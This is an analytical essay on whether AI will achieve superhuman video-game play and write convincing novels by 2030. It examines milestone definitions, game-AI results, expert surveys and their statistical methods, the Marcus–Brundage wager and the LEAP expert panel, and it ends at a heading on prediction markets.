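# Superhuman video-game play and convincing AI-written novels: how plausible by 2030?

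## What counts as superhuman play and as a convincing novel

Artificial intelligence researchers have long measured progress by concrete tasks, or milestones, such as beating a chess champion or folding laundry. Forecasters predict when these tasks will be achieved in surveys, wagers and prediction markets. Two such tasks are playing video games better than people do and writing a full-length novel that readers accept as competent human work. Each covers several achievements of very different difficulty, so neither is a single event that will or won't have happened by 2030. For example, AlphaStar, which Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league of human players in 2019 but could not play other games, such as chess.

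### How the systems learn

Early chess and checkers programs followed rules that their programmers wrote. Most later game-playing systems learned from experience, from examples, or from both. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward such as points or a win, and shifts towards the actions that led to reward. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the program has observed so far. In imitation learning, the program adjusts its policy until it reproduces the actions of human players in recorded games.

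AlphaStar used both imitation and reinforcement learning. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program ranked above 84% of human players after imitating anonymised human replays, and above 99.8% after 44 days of reinforcement learning against a league of its own variants. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that reinforcement learning needs a reward and a great deal of fresh play, which is hard to scale across many games, while imitation reproduces the uneven skill of the recorded players. A reward is even harder to define for fiction, since a novel has no score.

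A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to the text. Its context window is the amount of text it can process at once. If a half-finished book does not fit, the model works from a summary or the most recent chapters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen text or gameplay, such as a set of published novels. Many current models also accept images, so they can take a game's screen as input.

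A model only produces output, so to play a game it needs a harness, which is software that feeds it the game state, keeps its notes and turns its outputs into moves. Novel-writing programs use harnesses too. Both kinds of harness fit the general description in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), in which the model stays fixed while the software calls it repeatedly, tracks progress and chooses later queries based on earlier answers.

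### Four versions of beating people at games

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a popular scale that rates machine skill by the share of people a system outperforms. A competent system beats more than half of people, an expert system more than 90%, a virtuoso system more than 99% and a superhuman system everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as superhuman at Go and is not competent at anything else. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, is a virtuoso because it outperforms 99.8% of players. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* also said that the program could not beat the very best players.

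"Superhuman play" means play that beats the best human players, under stated conditions on practice, speed and what the system can see. The milestone has four versions, which differ in how many games the system has to cover.

The easiest standard is single-game mastery, where a specialist system, whose skill does not carry over to other games, beats expert players after special training. Next is ordinary completion, where one system finishes many games at the level of an ordinary player, perhaps slowly and after several failed attempts. Fast learning is harder because the system must pick up an unfamiliar game about as quickly as a person does. General superhuman play is the hardest and requires one system to beat the best players at nearly every game.

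This order applies to machines. A person who could beat StarCraft professionals could easily finish a children's adventure game, but specialist systems reached professional level at StarCraft without learning to play any other game.

Forecasts often leave unclear whether one trained system must play many games or whether one training method can produce a separate system for each. Luo and colleagues distinguish between reusing a training method and reusing a trained system. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method, ran with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, but it learned a separate model and policy for each. A laboratory that did this for every popular game, and won each time, would have a large collection of specialist systems. General superhuman play requires a generalist agent, a single system that plays many games, including games outside its training. "Outside its training"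 also needs a clear definition, because a new map in a familiar game is a much smaller change than a new game with different rules and controls.

### How the conditions change the verdict

Practice time matters most when judging whether a machine learns like a person. PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* reported DeepMind's estimate that 44 days of training gave each version of AlphaStar up to 200 years of play. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaGo probably played a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 games that the Go champion Lee Sedol has played in his life. The machines' wins are real, but they show mastery of a single game and are little evidence of fast learning.

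A fair test of fast learning gives both sides the same small budget. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 106 people play simplified versions of popular phone and computer games for two minutes each, then gave seven AI models two minutes of game time on the same 100 games. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, even though the game paused every second to let it think. Slow reactions do not seem to explain the gap, because the models did hardly better on puzzles and turn-based games, where reactions matter little. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the design will stay useful for longer than the score. Even this design does not equalise prior experience, since an adult has played other games for years and a language model has learned whatever its training text contained about games, so "equal practice" can only sensibly mean equal practice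 at the new game.

Differences in speed have distorted comparisons between AI and human players. When an early AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa in December 2018, the match seemed fair because AlphaStar's average rate of commands was lower than his, about 180 a minute against 270 in one match. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined the replays and found that MaNa's bursts were mostly harmless switching between groups of units, while AlphaStar saved its bursts for combat. Six times, AlphaStar averaged over 500 precise commands a minute for more than five seconds of fighting. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly managed that in battle, and concluded that speed had substantially influenced the match. DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar's command rate for the 2019 version.

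Language models can be too slow for games that don't pause. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a far quicker model that picks from a list of legal actions. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six types of game when the game waited for it. When the clock kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Jev averaged 13.51. Which model plays better therefore depends on whether the game waits, so anyone reporting that a model "beat" a game should say whether it did.

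Some systems also receive the game's state as data, whereas a human has to read a screen. AlphaStar received a list of visible units and their attributes. OpenAI Five, a specialist system for the team game Dota 2, read the game's state through a scripting interface, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). With such access, a system does not have to recognise objects, and the early AlphaStar did not have to move its view around the map either. MaNa won his only match against a version that had to move its view, but Korzekwa notes that this version had had half the training, so it remains unclear why MaNa won. Language models in *lmgame-Bench* (2025) also did better at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban when the harness supplied the board as symbols.

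The harness, the software around the model, can change a score as much as any of these. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the same and changed only the harness. With VISTA, an existing harness that turns each call to the model into at most one action, the model succeeded in 84.1% of runs on a set of browser games when the clock paused while it thought, and in 42.9% in real time. The team's own harness lets the model write a short program that watches the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds, until the program finishes or the screen changes in a way it was not written to handle. With that harness, the model succeeded in 80.0% of runs in real time.

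It seems right to count the harness as part of the system if the same harness serves all the games and nobody has written the solution to a particular game into it. The small program in AutoPILOT meets this condition because the model writes it during play. Success in these tests is still closer to ordinary completion than to superhuman play. In the 120 games that Zhao and colleagues assembled, the system had to reach the game's own goal but did not have to beat a human champion. A win counted even after earlier losses, as long as it came within 100 calls to the model and 2,000 seconds of game time.

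### Five versions of writing a novel

A game has a clear winner, but a novel's success depends on how a particular group of people judge it. Versions of the novel milestone differ mainly in who those people are.

The lowest standard for an AI-written novel is coherence at book length. The program must produce tens of thousands of words in which characters keep their names and histories, events have causes, and the ending follows from what came before. A book that meets this standard can still be dull or obviously machine-written.

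A convincing novel is a book-length work of fiction that readers take for competent human work when they aren't told its origin. As with games, the test conditions matter. Readers can't judge a plot from two pages, and a casual reader may miss problems that an editor would catch. Readers can also like a text without believing that a person wrote it. An AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a passage came from a language model, doesn't measure whether a novel is convincing, since a book can fool its readers and still fail the detector.

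A publishable novel is one that a publisher would buy on its merits without knowing that an AI wrote it. Self-publication is not evidence of this, because anyone can upload a file.

Above this level there are two separate standards, bestselling and prize-calibre. A bestseller has to sell many copies, which depends partly on the author's name, advertising and luck. The first openly AI-written novel on a bestseller list might sell because readers are curious about it. A prize-calibre novel is one that a jury would rank among the best of its year. Many books meet either standard without meeting the other. Prize-calibre comes last here because it requires the best writing.

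For all five versions, it matters a lot who did the work. Autonomous generation means the text comes from a short prompt, with no human choosing, rewriting or repairing along the way. A software harness may plan the book, draft it, and reject or revise chapters. Writing with AI help covers everything else, from a novelist who asks for synonyms to an editor who reshapes a machine's draft.

The human work of choosing among AI drafts is easy to overlook. If a program writes a convincing novel once in twenty tries, a person can read all twenty drafts and publish the good one, but the program alone still fails 95% of the time. Until the makers of a published book with an AI credit disclose how many drafts they discarded and what they changed, the book is weak evidence that a program can write a convincing novel on its own.

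| Milestone | Version | What would count | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Single-game mastery | A specialist system beats expert players at one game | Speed limits; game data or screen |
| Games | Ordinary completion | One system finishes many games at an ordinary player's level | Pauses, retries, game-specific help in the harness |
| Games | Fast learning | A system learns an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person | Equal practice at the new game |
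| Games | General superhuman play | One system beats the best players at nearly every game | One system or many specialists; how many games |
| Novel | Coherent book | A book-length text holds together to the end | Length; human repairs |
| Novel | Convincing novel | Readers, not told its origin, take it for competent human work | Whole book or excerpt; which readers |
| Novel | Publishable novel | A publisher would buy it on its merits | Whether the publisher knew the origin |
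| Novel | Bestseller | It sells enough to reach a recognised list | Publicity, author's name, novelty |
| Novel | Prize-calibre book | A literary jury would rank it among the year's best | Blind judging; human editing |

### What a date in a forecast means

Forecasts differ in whether they predict what someone could build or what someone will have built. In the surveys of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues run, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. A bet, by contrast, usually pays out only on a public result.

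When superhuman play of a game is feasible but hasn't been achieved, the reason is mostly a lack of motive. A company that could train an AI to master an obscure racing game may never see a reason to. An AI could also write a convincing novel without the public record showing it, if the person behind the book never discloses how it was written.

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they give a 30% chance should happen. Giving a convincing novel a 30% chance by 2030 is therefore not a prediction of failure, and the outcome alone would provide little evidence of whether the forecast was right.

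The 50% year turns this round. It is the year by which a forecast gives a milestone an even chance of having been reached, which leaves an equal chance that it comes later or never. Grace and colleagues build theirs in steps. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to the three points (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and rises towards one), averages the curves of all respondents, and reads off the year at which the average crosses 50%:

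F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n, and the 50% year is the t at which F(t) = 0.5.

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the task is feasible by year t. Averaging these probabilities can hide disagreement. If half the respondents are nearly certain that the task will be feasible by 2030 and the other half are nearly certain that it won't be, the 50% year is 2030, even though no respondent thinks the odds are even.

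The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the years at which they would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. When asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. A difference of two or three years between two surveys is therefore a poor basis for any conclusion about 2030.

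"By 2030" means by the end of 2030 unless a source says otherwise. A task that becomes feasible in December 2030, as the surveys define feasibility, would meet that deadline but might not be demonstrated until late 2031.

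## The surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a main source of researchers' forecasts for both milestones. AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, California, ran it with various collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A further round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026, but the task forecasts below all predate that round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports another team's 2019 survey of a similar group.

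### Respondents and questions

The 2016 and 2022 rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 people responded in 2016. For 2023, Grace and colleagues expanded the pool to six conferences and journals, offered each respondent $50 and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They received 2,778 responses (15%), about four times as many as in 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML meetings, and 524 (20%) responded. They used only 296 of those responses, mostly because the others had skipped the forecasting questions.

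Far fewer people estimated each date than these totals suggest. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent saw four of the 39 tasks, so each task drew around 250 estimates. In 2016, only 27 people gave a usable forecast for the bestseller task, and in 2019 only 35 did.

Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't respond in 2023. They found that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. They found little sign that this changed the overall results, but industry researchers probably see new systems earliest, so their low response rate could matter for tasks that are only a few years away. The team knew of no special forecasting skill among the respondents, and machine-learning researchers have no particular insight into what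 makes a novel sell.

The surveys differ in what has to happen by the forecast date. In the AI Impacts rounds, researchers estimate only when a task will be feasible, whether or not any laboratory attempts it. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", because outsiders can check that more easily. That standard is harder to meet, so if a forecast moved earlier between 2016 and 2019, researchers must have become more optimistic. If it moved later, they may only have been allowing for the delay between being able to do something and doing it.

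### How three answers become one date

Two numbers define the gamma curve that the survey team fits to each respondent's three answers. The shape, k, controls how it bends, and the scale, θ, stretches it along the time axis. Zhang and colleagues choose the two numbers by least squares, which means that they make the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three answers as small as possible in total. For a shape of 2, the probability that the task is feasible within t years is:

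F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

Suppose that two invented researchers, Anna and Ben, forecast the same task. Anna gives it a 10% chance within 1.6 years, 50% within 5 years and 90% within 11.7 years. Ben's answers for the same probabilities are 12.8, 40.3 and 93.4 years. Both sets of answers fit a curve of shape 2, with a scale of 3 for Anna and 24 for Ben. Grace and colleagues would average the two curves at every point in time:

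| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 12 | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| 22.5 | over 99% | 24% | 62% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |

The median of their two 50% answers is about 22.5 years, halfway between 5 and 40. The mean curve reaches 50% after only 12 years, because Anna is nearly certain it will happen by then and Ben gives it a small chance.

Zhang and colleagues calculated their headline dates differently. They took the median of everyone's shapes and the median of everyone's scales, and drew a single curve from the two. For Anna and Ben, this gives a shape of 2 and a scale of 13.5, and the curve reaches 50% after about 23 years, compared with 12 years for the mean curve. The median curve is also steeper, climbing from 10% to 90% between years 7 and 53, while the mean curve takes from about year 2 to year 72. Zhang and colleagues saw the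 same difference in steepness in their real data. They preferred the median method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers.

It can still produce odd results because it takes the two medians separately. It can combine one person's shape with another person's scale and give a date that hardly anyone had in mind. This seems to have happened with the 2016 forecasts for Atari games. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of ten years, and those asked for the probability ten years ahead gave a median of 50%. Both answers imply 2026, but the combined curve reached 50% only in late 2033.

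A gamma curve also represents "never" and "already" poorly. It always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a firm belief that something will never happen. Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years, which gives a curve that stays at zero for any period that matters. If one respondent in five believed a task would never be feasible, the other four would have to average 62.5% before the mean curve reached 50%. The curve also starts at zero on the day of the survey, so a task that some laboratory had already completed would still get a date in the future. Such tasks could be on the list because the team kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it.

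### Two ways of asking the same question

AI Impacts asks for forecasts in two formats, which it calls framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents name the year by which an event reaches a given probability, and in the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it happens by a given date. The fixed-probabilities framing tends to produce earlier forecasts. For machines outperforming workers at every task, it produced a forecast time half as long as the fixed-years framing did.

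Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2019. They describe forecasts in the fixed-probabilities framing as 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to forecasts about 43% shorter. They don't know the cause and call for research on it. One plausible explanation is that asking about 10, 20 and 50 years from now suggests to respondents that the event could be decades away.

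The pattern is less regular for individual tasks. In 2016 the two groups agreed about Atari but disagreed about the strategy game StarCraft II. People who named a year gave a median of 5 years for a 50% chance, while people who gave probabilities put the chance at only 55% after 10 years. Each StarCraft group had 12 members, so random variation alone could explain the gap.

The fixed dates also changed between surveys. In 2019 they were 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, and the median respondent gave the bestseller task probabilities of 0%, 8% and 20%. The year when that respondent's probability would reach 50% is later than all three dates, so estimating it depends entirely on how the fitted curve continues past 10 years.

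Describing the goal differently can change a forecast even more than the choice of framing does. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the full automation of all occupations, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the team could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

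### The dates for games and for the novel

The task descriptions in the table are slightly shortened. The dates are 50% years from Zhang and colleagues, who applied their median method to their own data and to the 2016 answers. An asterisk marks a simpler figure, the median answer of the people who named a year. A dash means Zhang and colleagues give no figure. The last column, from Grace and colleagues, shows how far the average answer for the 50% year moved between 2022 and 2023, with the most extreme answers left out.

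| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | Change in years, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, using no game-specific knowledge | late 2033 | 2024 | 0.4 later |
| Beat human novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, with no game-specific knowledge | – | not asked | 1.6 earlier |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen | 2021* | not asked | 0.5 later |
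| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | mid-2020 | late 2022 | 0.2 earlier |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than 10 minutes of play | – | not asked | 2.4 earlier |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | – | not asked | 1.6 earlier |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | mid-2021 | not asked | 1.0 earlier |
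| Explain a machine's moves, in any computer game it plays well, to a layperson's satisfaction | 2026* | 2026* | 1.8 earlier |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2059 | 2034 | 6.1 earlier |

Grace and colleagues name the six tasks in the 2023 survey whose 50% year was more than ten years away. They include wiring a house and proving publishable theorems, and the closest to a game is working out the physical laws of a virtual world, at 12 years. None of the tasks in the table is among the six, so the researchers gave every task in the table at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

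Most of these game tasks are much narrower than "playing video games better than people". The StarCraft, Angry Birds and poker tasks each test mastery of a single game. The first Atari task covers a whole library of old games but sets no limit on practice, so a separate specialist system for each game could pass it. The tasks about Go, unfamiliar games and 20 minutes of Atari do test fast learning, although two of them only require the system to match or beat a novice. The table has no question about when one system will beat the best players at nearly every game, so the surveys offer no date for general superhuman play. Zhang and colleagues list a somewhat closer question, about finishing open-world games such as Minecraft faster than any human, but their tables of answers have no row for it.

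The bestseller task is also an awkward substitute for a convincing novel. A short story counts, so a system could pass without sustaining a plot for 300 pages. The list ranks books by sales, so no level of writing quality guarantees a place on it. The task description also sets no limit on human editing, whereas several other tasks in the 2023 survey, such as building a payment website, require the system to work without further human input.

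### Why the novel has three early dates

Early survey forecasts for an AI bestseller can be reported as 2034, 2046 or 2059. The two later dates come from the same group of researchers, surveyed in 2016. Fifteen of them named the year by which they gave it an even chance, and their median answer was 30 years away, or 2046. Another 12 gave probabilities, with medians of 20% for 2036 and 62% for 2066. Zhang and colleagues combined both sets of answers with their median method and got 2059. The original team averaged the probability curves instead, so its date for the same answers may differ from both figures.

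The 2034 date comes from the 2019 survey, using the same median method. It matches the median answer of 15 years among the 17 people who named a year. Their mean answer was 73 years because one of them wrote 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop of about 25 years may reflect advances in language models built on the transformer, a type of neural network. The change in wording can't explain the drop, because it should have made the date later. In 2019 the system had to write a novel that actually reached the list.

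There are good reasons to doubt the size of the drop, though. It comes from comparing 27 people with 35 different people, and the team found no statistically significant difference for this task. The fixed-years respondents also saw much nearer dates in 2019 than in 2016, which may have made their forecasts earlier. The team contacted everyone from the 2016 survey again, and those who replied hadn't become more optimistic. Among those who named years, forecasts across all their tasks were somewhat later in 2019 than in 2016.

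The move between 2022 and 2023 is better supported because the samples were larger. The bestseller forecast moved 6.1 years earlier (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7 years), the largest such shift among the 32 tasks in both rounds. The average 50% year for those tasks moved by only one year, and 11 of the tasks moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, so it makes sense that a writing task moved more than Atari or StarCraft. The result would miss the usual threshold for significance after a strict correction for testing so many tasks. But the forecast moved in the same direction in 2019 and 2023, with mostly different respondents, which I would expect from a real change of opinion more than from noise.

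### Which forecasts came early or late

Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts with what had happened by 1 January 2022. They took each milestone's forecast probability of completion by that date and simulated 10,000 possible outcomes. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.9 milestones would be completed on average, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, and two were. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one was completed. Researchers had expected slightly more progress than occurred, but the difference means little with counts this small.

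Both completed milestones were games. In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the standard human scores on Atari games. This came 13 years earlier than the 2016 forecast calculated by the median method, and about six years before 2026, the date both groups of respondents expected. Five or six months before the announcement, the 2019 respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of success within a year at a median of 10%.

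The poker forecast was closer. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em in July 2019, about two years before the 50% year on the median method. The 2016 respondents who named a year gave a median of three years, which was almost exactly right.

AI reached the StarCraft milestone after 2021, the median answer. The task was to beat the best human players using video input. In 2019, AlphaStar did not beat the very best players, and it received the game's state as data, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as using video input.

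Judged by public results, the Angry Birds forecast was also too early. The 2016 answers implied a 50% chance that a program would beat the best players by 2020, but none had done so by January 2022. It is less clear that the task was infeasible, because academic laboratories with modest computing power had won the annual competition in most years, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large company may have tried. The competition's organisers, however, thought the task was too hard because deep learning suited it poorly. If a wealthy laboratory could have won within a year, the 2016 forecast was right even though nobody demonstrated it.

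Forecasts about writing are harder to score because few people have run the exact tests. The task closest to fiction whose forecast date has passed is writing a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and gets past plagiarism detectors. In 2016, the researchers who named a year gave a median of 2023, while those who gave probabilities reached 50% only for 2036. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2022 that language models might already be able to do this, but knew of no test. If they were right, models could do it slightly earlier than the first group forecast and about 14 years earlier than the second group did.

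AI has therefore run ahead of some forecasts in games as well as in writing. Atari was the clearest case of a milestone reached early. The game milestones that were reached late required a system to beat the very best players, and StarCraft also required it to play from the screen.

More recent results mainly concern the task of learning an unfamiliar game. In the two-minute test by Ying and colleagues, the best model scored far below the median human. This suggests that the models tested weren't yet close to doing the survey task, but it doesn't settle whether the task is feasible now. The survey task allows up to ten minutes and requires only a novice's level, and the models tested are no longer current. The task isn't overdue yet, since the forecast's 50% year could be as late as 2033.

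The dates forecast in 2016 and 2019 for an AI-written bestseller (2034, 2046 and 2059) haven't passed yet either. An AI system that could write such a book by 2030 would be earlier than all three forecasts.

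## A wager, an expert panel and prediction markets

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on the pace of AI. Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, expects fast progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including one about video games and another about books. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

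| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
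| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The game task tests fast learning. It is harder than the survey task about unfamiliar games, which only requires a system to match a novice, but a system could pass the game task without beating a good player. The book task requires prize-calibre work in non-fiction as well as fiction, so one superb novel wouldn't be enough. It also allows only "little or no human involvement", which rules out a book that needed heavy editing by a person.

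A panel of judges that both men agree on will settle the bet and may take months. The judges are supposed to decide what is technically feasible at modest cost, so a task can count even if no company has built a system for it. As a guide, Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may tailor a system to a task somewhat, but ten completely separate systems would not satisfy the terms.

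### What the odds imply

If Brundage wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. With p as the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when:

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), so p = 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%

On these terms, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, and for Marcus if he thinks Brundage's chance is below that. Even if Marcus gave Brundage an 80% chance, he would come out $2,400 ahead on average. Marcus's acceptance therefore reveals very little about his beliefs, and the two men later added a warning to readers not to infer them from the odds.

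The donation terms also make the 91% weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence. Both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 either way, and the bet decides only who picks the charity. The break-even point is still 91%, because he will direct $22,000 if he wins and nothing if he loses. But losing will matter little to him if he approves of the charity Marcus picks.

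Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the ten tasks, so he doesn't strictly need the books. But a system that can't write a Pulitzer-caliber book probably can't write an Oscar-caliber screenplay either. If AI failed at both, he would need it to succeed at all eight other tasks, including the video games and a Nobel-caliber discovery.

Brundage can't win unless AI succeeds at one or more of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. Even if the other seven tasks were certain, his overall chance would reach 91% only if the chance of failing at all three were about 9%. If the three were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 55%, because 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.09. They aren't independent, and 55% isn't Brundage's own forecast for the books, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how likely success at the very top of human ability must be within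 three years for him to have a 91% chance of winning.

The wager's overall result will be poor evidence about either milestone. Brundage could win even if AI failed at both the games and the books, as long as it did everything else. If AI managed both but failed at three other tasks, Marcus would win. Only a separate verdict on each task would show whether AI had reached these two milestones.

### Where the bet stands

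Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, initially favoured Marcus. On 6 January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage...* showed 83% for Marcus and 17% for Brundage, based on 54 forecasters. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet would lose about $16,000 on average. The site's users were more optimistic about AI on a related question, putting the chance that an AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 at 99%. The forecast on the bet dates from a week after the bet began, so it predates the models released in 2025 and 2026.

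Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded this prediction as correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The same collection quotes Brundage, who in 2025 very roughly expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

In early September 2026 Marcus called GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, impressive and said that reports suggested a genuine advance. In the same post, reproduced in gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus has a stake in that verdict, and it looks strict for the reading task, but nobody seems to dispute that AI has yet to write Pulitzer-caliber books.

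The consultancy Forrester objects, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than general intelligence. This is a fair point about the books, since very few people could write a Pulitzer winner. Brundage could lose the bet even if AI could write a convincing novel, because such a novel could still fall well short of a Pulitzer.

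### The expert panel and its 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of the survey's first three rounds in November 2025. The panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. One question gave them three scenarios for the end of 2030.

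In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days and weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI writes respectable short stories, but its novels still need heavy human rewriting to remove plot holes and keep the style consistent. A moderate scenario falls between the two.

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. To count, an AI must do the task for no more than a suitable professional would earn in the same time. It must usually also be at least as reliable as professionals, so a program that wrote one excellent novel in twenty attempts might not qualify.

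Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one. An announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, described the 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario itself. This dropped an important qualification, because a world can resemble one scenario more than the other two without matching all of it.

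*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the same forum, pointed out a more basic mistake. The experts had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes. After the post's author and another forum writer, titotal, pressed the point, the institute corrected both the report and the announcement by 2 December 2025. The corrected statement is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

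Suppose an expert named Carla is sure that the panel will still be divided in 2030 and that 23% of it will choose the rapid scenario. Another expert, Dev, thinks the evidence will be so clear by then that everyone will agree, with a 23% chance that they all choose rapid. Both expect a 23% share on average, but Carla sees no chance that the rapid scenario will win a majority, while Dev sees a 23% chance. Dev might not even answer 23%, since he thinks it most likely that nobody will choose rapid.

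If the answers are averages over possible outcomes, as Carla's and Dev's are, the average expert's probability that half the panel or more will choose the rapid scenario could be anywhere from zero to 46%. It can't be higher, because a 46% chance of exactly half the votes already produces an expected share of 23%.

One of the report's authors defended the question in a reply to the post, arguing that nobody can directly measure whether progress has been "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the experts who predicted them well. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but the answer still isn't a probability.

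The post also criticised the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one includes AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and there is no option for stagnation, so respondents might treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. The report's author answered that people could still choose "slow" as the best match for an even slower world, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy and colleagues describe it as progress that levels off close to current abilities. The 28% for the slow scenario is hard to interpret when there is so much disagreement about how much progress that scenario involves.

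We can infer very little about novels from the panel's forecasts, because panelists in 2030 will have to choose a scenario as a whole. They may well choose the moderate scenario if AI writes superb novels but hasn't cured any cancers, and they may choose the rapid one if AI transforms research but writes dull fiction. The chance of a Pulitzer-worthy AI novel by 2030 could therefore be higher or lower than the chance of the rapid scenario, and the panel didn't give a probability for either.

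The panel's answers are also consistent with AI writing a convincing novel. The three shares must add up to 100%, so the average expert expected about 49% of the panel to choose the moderate scenario. AI progress can fall well short of the rapid scenario and still produce programs that write competent novels without much human rewriting.

### A market on randomly chosen games

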